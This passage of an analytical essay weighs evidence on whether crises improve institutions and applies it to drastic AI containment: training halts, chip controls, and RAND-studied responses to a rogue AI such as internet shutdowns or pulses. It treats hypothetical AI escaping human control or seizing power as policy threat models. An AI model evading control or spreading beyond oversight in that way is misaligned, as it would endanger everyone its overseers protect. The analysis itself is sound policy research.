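Mahmalat and Curran want researchers to pay more attention to how people perceive a crisis. This is sensible, because politicians respond to what voters and business leaders think is happening. But it could bring back the circular reasoning Rodrik criticised if a situation counts as a crisis only once people want reform.

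A safer method is to measure how far conditions have fallen from their earlier level, such as the gap between income per head and its previous peak. A researcher can calculate this without knowing whether reform followed. Mahmalat reports that two studies using such measures found a link with reform in six of seven tests. This gives some support to the hopeful view, though one study covered only Latin America between 1985 and 1995, when most governments there were liberalising anyway.

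### The 2026 review of published cases

Researchers on public policy more often study crises one or two at a time. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviews twenty years of this work, narrowing 1,388 records to 86 studies that covered 121 cases. Only 35.5% of the cases came with an explicit definition of a crisis. The rest mostly used phrases such as "window of opportunity" or "shock" without explaining them. The review had already excluded 24 studies that gave neither a label nor a definition, so the share with a definition is presumably lower in the wider literature.

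About 85% of the 86 studies reported a change in what governments did, such as a new law or an adjusted tax. That figure can't be read as the share of crises that change policy, because Capano and colleagues kept only studies that discuss how crises and change are related, and scholars are more likely to write such a study when something has changed. Suppose that 1,000 crises occur and 100 of them lead to new policies. Scholars write about 85 of those 100 and 15 of the other 900. An accurate review of their work would find change in 85% of cases, although the true rate was 10%.

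In nearly a third of the cases that Capano and colleagues could classify in their review, politicians used the crisis to push through a larger change, often one they had already wanted. After the Fukushima accident, for example, opponents of nuclear power in Germany got the government to agree to close the country's reactors by 2022. In other cases, governments just tried to get through the crisis. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia made mostly minor and temporary changes to social policy during COVID-19.

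The most common explanation in the 86 studies was framing, meaning that politicians persuaded others to see the problem in a new way. Explanations based on power and conflict were less common. Capano and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the theories scholars prefer, which seems likely. Persuasion is also easier to document, because it leaves speeches to quote, while a deal to buy off a rival may leave no record.

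### Disasters followed by revolutions

*Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2013), by Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues, used synthetic controls, the method that Barone and Mocetti applied to the Italian earthquakes, to study large natural disasters. Only the very largest disasters lowered output for long, and this result depended on two countries that had revolutions in 1979, Iran and Nicaragua. After accounting for the revolutions, the paper found no significant effect on growth from even the largest disasters.

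This suggests that political upheaval after a disaster can do more economic damage than the disaster itself, but it doesn't show that the disasters caused the upheaval. In Nicaragua, the 1972 earthquake that destroyed the capital probably contributed to the revolution, although that came seven years later. The ruling Somoza family enriched itself from the aid, and many former supporters turned against it. In Iran, mass protests against the shah were already under way when an earthquake struck the east of the country in September 1978.

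### A database of historical crises

In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) compiled a database of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, because earlier work had concentrated on a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome. For each crisis they recorded consequences such as wars and epidemics, as well as reforms such as constitutional changes. These outcomes varied widely and were uncorrelated with one another, and the researchers concluded that there is no "typical" crisis.

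Taken at face value, this means that a crisis with a civil war was no more likely to bring reform than one without. That counts against the idea that a deeper shock does more to free a society to reform. However, historians often have to guess what happened in ancient societies, and errors in the data can hide a real correlation.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, is bleaker. It reports that the vast majority of cases led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. The researchers think many crises build up in a similar way. The rich use their power to get richer, ordinary people get poorer, and too many ambitious people compete for too few top positions, while the state becomes less able to deal with these problems.

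A few societies reformed before the worst happened. Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025) describes the four that Hoyer and his colleagues studied in detail: the early Roman Republic, Britain in the time of the Chartists, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the early twentieth century. In Rome, the common people repeatedly went on strike until the aristocrats, who needed them as soldiers, gave them a share of power. Britain extended the vote and improved working conditions after decades of protest. Russia freed its serfs, but nobles resisted and weakened the reforms, and revolution came in 1917.

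In the successful cases, enough of the elite accepted reform, and growth or conquest gave them new wealth to share. Foreign enemies also gave rulers a reason to keep their people loyal. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, adds that Rome and England eased pressure at home by sending people abroad.

Four cases are a small sample, and Resilience warns that they may be cherry-picked. The policy summary is also imprecise about some of its history. It describes Theodore Roosevelt as part of a reforming coalition with J. P. Morgan and John Rockefeller, although his government sued companies belonging to both men. It contrasts these reformers with Egypt's Mamluks, who built monuments instead of helping people during the plague, and says their empire collapsed not long afterwards. But the Mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, 170 years after the plague arrived.

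The averted crises challenge the hopeful view that catastrophes produce better institutions. In these societies, fear of catastrophe led to reform while the state could still collect taxes and carry out its decisions. The reforms took decades and many separate laws. Hoyer and colleagues point out that the people with the most power to reform are least willing to do so when reform is most needed.

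### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases in which a shock might have changed political institutions. It leaves out the city fires and the Italian earthquakes of 1976 and 1980 because researchers mostly measured land values and output in those cases. An outside guarantor is a foreign power, a higher level of government or an international body that could pay for a new arrangement or help to enforce it. The ratings are rough judgements.

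| Case | Old elite weakened | Administration intact | Plan ready beforehand | Outside guarantor | Change in institutions | Years until the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek palaces, about 1200 BC | Yes | No | No | No | City-states, with democracy in Athens | 692 |
| Western Roman Empire, 476 | Partly | No | No | No | Parliaments in some kingdoms | 712 |
| England, 1348 | Partly | Yes | No | No | End of serfdom | About 150 |
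| Eastern Europe, 1348 | No | Unclear | No | No | Stricter serfdom | 150 to 300 |
| Germany, 1918 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Democracy until 1933 | 1 |
| West Germany, 1945 | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Lasting democracy | 4 |
| East Germany, 1945 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | One-party dictatorship | 4 |
| Japan, 1945 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasting democracy | 2 |
| Chernobyl treaties, 1986 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Binding duty to warn other states | Under 1 |
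| United States, 2001 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Stronger presidency, weaker checks | Under 1 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Elections, but a much weaker state | 2 |
| Aceh, 2004 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Peace and elected self-government | 2 |
| Sri Lanka, 2004 | No | Yes | No | No | None, and war resumed | None |
| New Orleans schools, 2005 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Better schools, less local control | Under 1 |
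| Haiti, 2010 | No | No | No | Partly | Weaker state | Under 1 |
| Pandemic treaty, 2020 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Text adopted, not in force | Not yet |

In five of these cases, institutions improved within a decade and the improvement lasted: West Germany, Japan, the Chernobyl treaties, Aceh and, with reservations, New Orleans. In all five, at least part of the administration survived and someone had at least a partial plan. In all but the Chernobyl treaties, the old elite also lost some of its power and an outsider backed the new arrangement. Germany in 1918 started from a similar position but had no outside backer, and its democracy lasted 14 years.

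Weakening the old elite, which Olson thought so important, achieved little where the administration fell too, as in Iraq and, for centuries, in Greece.

The same conditions can produce bad institutions. East Germany met all four conditions at least in part, and the Soviet Union, its guarantor, used them to build a dictatorship. In the United States in 2001, working institutions and ready proposals helped Congress expand surveillance within weeks. A plan speeds up change whether it is good or bad, but change doesn't always require one. English serfdom ended slowly without a plan.

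The evidence for a link between plans and lasting improvements is weak, and its strength depends on how partial plans are counted. Nine of the 16 cases had at least part of a plan, and all five lasting improvements were among them. If plans made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If partial plans are not counted, only four cases had a plan, and three of the five improvements were among those four. A result at least that strong would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

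Hindsight inflates even these figures, because a plan that someone used is much easier to find than one that nobody used. The economist Paul Collier wrote a development plan for Haiti at the UN's request a year before the earthquake. It dealt mainly with jobs and infrastructure, so Haiti is marked "no" in the table, but if the country had flourished, historians might well be crediting Collier's plan. The cases also aren't independent, since West Germany, East Germany and Japan all lost the same war, and two of the five successes come from it.

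## What the evidence implies for drastic AI containment

The invasion of Iraq was a shock that governments chose, partly to prevent what they said would be a worse danger. Some proposals for dealing with dangerous AI involve the same kind of choice. Drastic AI containment means accepting serious damage in order to stop or disable advanced AI, and the amount of damage would vary enormously with the measure. A treaty that halted the training of new AI models would cost companies and investors a lot of money, but hospitals and tax offices would keep working. Shutting down the internet to stop an AI that had escaped human control could be one of the worst disasters in history.

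### Slowdowns, halts and limits on chips

By late 2026 even the companies building the most advanced AI said they wanted to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking developers to pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also called for independent safety auditors and international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026).

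No disaster preceded this change. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). But a company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should go slower until someone sets a limit. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and within four days ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

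In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" that would stop AI development altogether. American voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres that November, but Krueger thinks blocking new data centres isn't enough and wants governments to control the chips.

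Developers use huge numbers of specialised chips to train a model, and then use chips to run it for customers. Today's AI chips can do both. Krueger and 25 colleagues propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved ones. People could keep using existing AI services, but a stolen or smuggled chip would not help anyone build a more powerful system. They think governments could find and control more than 99.9% of the chips that already exist.

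If the world has 20 million AI chips, up to 20,000 would still be missing under the plan. That is nearly as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and newer chips are much faster. Someone would still have to gather them in one place and power them without anyone noticing, so the plan would make secret training much harder but wouldn't rule it out.

Milder proposals are based on the controls on nuclear material. For instance, governments would track shipments of advanced chips and help companies protect their trained models from theft.

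### Measures that would be disasters themselves

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered a much worse situation, in which a hostile AI has spread to computers around the world and threatens a catastrophe. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system.

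According to Vox, the three options have mixed chances of success and carry a significant risk of collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Losing the internet would disrupt payments, hospitals and food deliveries. An AI built to attack another AI might also harm other people's computers. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such options as if they would work, without thinking them through.

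A series of failures in November 2026 suggests how much depends on shared networks. Within about ten days, Microsoft's email and office software failed worldwide, several large American banks had outages, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day, as Edwards (2026) reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*. A deliberate global shutdown would affect far more services at once and might last much longer.

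The causes of these failures are only partly clear. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, at first suggested that fast AI programs might have overwhelmed older systems. On 18 November the director of national intelligence and the FBI's deputy director told Congress that they had found no sign of an attack (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). By then many officials and lawmakers blamed a rush to fix security flaws that AI had discovered, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026).

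That explanation doesn't fit the grounding of flights very well. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a new router on a faulty fibre-optic line. A flood of messages then overwhelmed the network. The work was part of a programme to replace old copper wire. The FAA's contractor put more of the blame on an incompatibility between two types of router.

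JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug, and Apple blamed its own problems that month on an internal update. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a data scientist as saying that "no one has fully explained anything". AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the failures by finding flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them, but nobody has shown that an AI system caused them.

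### Would an AI disaster bring good rules?

Efforts to set international rules on AI are deadlocked, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty. China won't let outsiders inspect its models or how it trains them. Countries without advanced AI of their own worry that strict rules would cut off their access to it.

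Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could break this deadlock by forcing quick decisions and weakening those who block agreement. They don't want a crisis, and they concede that past ones "have not reliably produced good governance". They therefore recommend that governments prepare now by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance which uses of AI are unacceptable, giving their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and setting up hotlines between rival governments.

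One of their examples is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed new rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both reforms built on existing arrangements, which supports their advice to prepare. The board replaced a forum founded in 1999, and the capital rules were the third version of an agreement from 1988. AI has no comparable body with agreed rules to tighten.

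Researchers who favour an immediate halt to advanced AI development are more pessimistic. In 2026 they proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. A warning shot is an event short of final disaster that makes a larger danger clear. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough for governments to act. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must believe that AI caused it and turn against AI development in response. A workable policy must be ready.

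They think a pandemic that someone created with AI's help would fail on two of these. Investigators might never prove that AI was involved, since they still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from. Governments would also want better AI to design vaccines and spot the next outbreak. Similarly, in a war, a public that sees robots saving its soldiers' lives by fighting in their place will want more of them, even if they look frightening on film.

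A cyberattack on essential services seems more promising as a warning. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for petrol, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The attack made a stronger impression on the public than a technically harder one in 2015 that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. But if such attacks grow worse gradually, people may get used to them, and companies will offer AI as the best defence.

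The response to November's outages fits this worry, though they weren't AI disasters. Officials wanted newer technology and better maintenance. The transportation secretary nearly doubled his FAA funding request, to $50 billion, and Mullin planned to ask companies for more warning of large software fixes. Officials already had a programme for replacing the air traffic system, so the outages gave them a chance to ask for more money.

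A long list of criteria can make success look less likely than it is. Suppose an AI disaster happens and has an 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria. If these chances were independent, it would meet all seven only 21% of the time (0.8^7). But they aren't independent, because a disaster vivid enough to frighten people is also more likely to turn them against AI. There may also be several disasters. With five, each with a 21% chance of meeting all seven criteria, the chance that at least one does is about 69%, provided people don't get used to them.

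The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne are more open to the idea that accidents could save us. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), they consider several ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a ban on research that makes AI more powerful, which they think accidents could lead to.

The dispute is partly about how much change a disaster has to produce. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to cooperate, which could begin with a modest rule such as the duty to report nuclear accidents, introduced after Chernobyl. A lasting ban on advanced AI would require rival governments to give up a technology they think could decide wars. Accidents have led individual countries to abandon a technology. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but France kept its reactors. If one country banned advanced AI after an accident, its rivals could carry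 on developing it.

Governments would also have to agree on what had happened. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If the United States blamed a Chinese model, or China blamed an American one, the accusation could prevent cooperation.

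An AI disaster would therefore probably bring some new rules, most likely on reporting and security. A ban is less likely, though the September statements and Krueger's account of public opinion suggest that support for one can grow without a disaster.

### Would the disruption improve institutions?

In the historical cases, quick and lasting improvements mostly came where four conditions held at least in part. The table rates a planned halt and an emergency shutdown on each condition. The ratings are rough guesses, since nobody has tried either.

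| Condition | Planned halt on training | Emergency shutdown of shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Old elite weakened | Partly | Unclear |
| Administration intact | Yes | Partly at best |
| Plan ready beforehand | Partly | No |
| Outside guarantor | Only if major powers police one another | No, if the shutdown is worldwide |

A planned halt does better, but mostly because it would disrupt so little. Any improvement would come from the treaty and the inspectors who enforced it. A halt could even protect incumbents. Under Krueger's plan, chips would run only approved models, so whoever approved the models would have great power over the industry. Companies with approved models would have good reason to lobby against approving others. They would be a small group with a lot to gain, the kind Olson thought would organise most easily.

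Governments could reduce this risk by letting courts review the approvals and by giving the halt an end date that only a new vote could extend. If the danger remains at that date, though, supporters have to win the argument again, perhaps after people have stopped worrying.

An emergency shutdown would damage government administration first. Tax offices, courts and benefit agencies now keep most of their records on computers and pay their staff electronically. If these systems stayed down for months, governments would face some of the problems Haiti's did after its earthquake, though fewer of their officials would have died. Large companies with their own generators and stores of cash might cope better than small ones, which would strengthen some of the incumbents that reformers hoped to weaken.

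A worldwide shutdown would also leave nobody outside it to help. The American government paid to rebuild New Orleans's schools, and foreign monitors oversaw the peace in Aceh. The money and the monitors came from places those disasters had spared. If every country lost its networks at once, each government would look after its own people first.

The power to order a shutdown would be dangerous in itself. In November 2019 Iran's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about a week while its security forces killed protesters. A ruler who could cut off access in the name of AI safety would have a better excuse, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the threat was real.

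The evidence gives little reason to expect an emergency shutdown to improve institutions, and some reason to expect it to make them worse. A planned halt might leave a useful inspection agency in place, but governments can create one without a shock.

### Would a second attempt at AI go better?

Some people might still hope that a collapse would give humanity a fresh start, with more time to prepare for advanced AI. William MacAskill has built a simple model relevant to this hope. It concerns existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses any prospect of a good future. He defines a catastrophic setback as a disaster that sets civilisation's technology back by at least a century.

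Suppose that humanity has a probability p of suffering an existential catastrophe while it develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If it survives, it then has a probability q of suffering a catastrophic setback. The survivors eventually rebuild, develop superintelligence again and face the same risk p. The total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p

If p is small, the setback adds about q × p. When both are 10%, the total rises from 10% to 10.9%. If setbacks can recur, the total becomes p / (1 − (1 − p)q). With p still at 10%, recurrence barely changes the total when q is 10%, but when q is 50% the total rises to about 18%.

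Some of the setbacks MacAskill considers could result from attempts to contain AI. People might defeat an AI that tried to seize power but destroy most of the electrical grid in the process. He also imagines a slower decline, in which frightened societies ban advanced AI while their populations shrink, and over centuries they lose the ability to run complex industries. A ban alone would be unlikely to cause such a decline.

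The model assumes that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. MacAskill doubts that survivors would keep much of what people had learned about AI safety. Few people have this knowledge, and most of the records are on drives that decay without power and maintenance. But survivors would have strong reasons to recover what they could, and the most important ideas might fit in a short printed book.

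The second risk also depends on what kind of uncertainty p represents. If each attempt is like rolling a die, surviving one doesn't make the next any safer. But if safe AI is either easy or impossible, and we don't know which, a society that had built it safely once would know it was easy, and another attempt would add little risk. The truth is probably in between, so q × p may overstate the risk for AI itself. It could also understate it, if the survivors were poorer or worse governed.

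MacAskill expects a society that recovered from collapse to be less democratic than today's. According to the 2025 essay that questions his confidence, democracy arose independently about four times among 74 major civilisations: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. If each of 36 new societies had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%.

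The author treats this count as weak evidence, and Claude, an AI model, compiled most of the data. Having one democracy would also help little if a dictatorship built superintelligence first. The better argument is that some existing democracies would probably survive, because they tend to be rich and several are in places that a nuclear winter would affect less. But even a temporary decline in democracy could become permanent if the people in power at the time built their values into a superintelligent AI.

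Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, has changed his mind about whether to work on preventing catastrophes. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), he argued that disasters make war more likely and that war makes countries race to build dangerous technology. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb, and rivalry with India helped drive Pakistan's nuclear programme. He thought a cautious, cooperative world would build AI more safely, so preventing catastrophes might be worthwhile even for people who care only about reducing suffering.

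In a July 2015 note, he said he had become less hopeful about this and no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. His main reason was that some disasters, such as an engineered disease, might kill everyone, and on a view that counts only suffering, extinction would prevent future suffering. Most people reject that view, and he had not decided that collapse improves institutions, so his change of mind gives them no reason to welcome a collapse.

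Tomasik also lists some possible benefits of catastrophes. Slower technological progress might leave more time to think about its dangers, and a shared threat can bring enemies together. He calls the second idea extremely speculative and notes that wars usually lead to more wars. He thinks people should never support catastrophes, even if they would improve the long-run future, because so many others care about preventing the immediate harm.

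A simple calculation shows what anyone who hopes for a better second attempt has to believe. The numbers are only an illustration. Let p₁ be the existential risk from developing advanced AI now, d the chance that a collapse itself ends in extinction, and p₂ the risk when the survivors eventually develop AI. The collapse lowers the total risk only if

d + (1 − d) × p₂ < p₁

If p₁ is 20%, p₂ must be below about 15.8% when d is 5%, and below about 11.1% when d is 10%. When d is 20% or more, no second attempt can be safe enough.

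The collapse might also fail to stop AI, as the mixed prospects of Vermeer's options suggest. If there is a 50% chance that the survivors still face the original 20% risk, and d is 5%, p₂ must be below 11.6% for the collapse to reduce the total risk. MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, and he guesses that a second attempt would be riskier. In his example, the first attempt carries a 5% risk and the second 20%, so a collapse would make things much worse even if it carried no direct risk of extinction.

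None of this includes the deaths from the collapse itself. Suppose a collapse that doesn't kill everyone kills half of the world's 8 billion people. With d at 5%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 4.2 billion, compared with 1.6 billion from going ahead with a 20% risk that AI kills everyone. A safer second attempt would benefit only later generations, so anyone who favors a collapse has to accept billions of extra deaths today for an improvement that nobody can predict with any confidence. Even Kemp, who thinks past collapses often helped ordinary people, doesn't want one now.

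### Containment as prevention

Someone can reject the hope that collapse improves institutions and still support drastic containment. The argument for prevention is that advanced AI might do so much harm that stopping it is justified despite the damage this would cause. That argument doesn't depend on the shock weakening an elite or leading to better courts.

The case for a drastic containment measure depends on how much it reduces the danger and how much harm it does. Suppose an emergency shutdown would kill 50 million people but cut the chance that AI kills all 8 billion by five percentage points. It would save 400 million lives in expectation, a strong argument for it if nothing less harmful would work. But if only one in ten of the alarms that trigger a shutdown is real, the average reduction in risk is half a percentage point. The expected saving then falls to 40 million lives, and the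 shutdown does more harm than good.

False alarms are a real possibility. In November a cabinet secretary publicly suggested that AI was behind the outages, and about two weeks later Congress heard about the badly installed router. He wasn't proposing a shutdown, but officials facing a suspected rogue AI might have hours to decide whether to order one, with evidence no better than his.

Mistakes about a planned halt would be easier to correct. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, governments could lift the halt after losing some years of progress in medicine and other fields. That loss could be large, and a halt could fail if some countries cheated. But courts, hospitals and power stations would still be working when officials had to decide whether to end it.

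This is a good reason to prepare limited measures early. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend procedures for shutting down individual models, better monitoring, and rules agreed in advance on when governments may step in. If these worked, operators could stop a dangerous system before it spread, and governments would be less likely to have to consider the options Vermeer studied.
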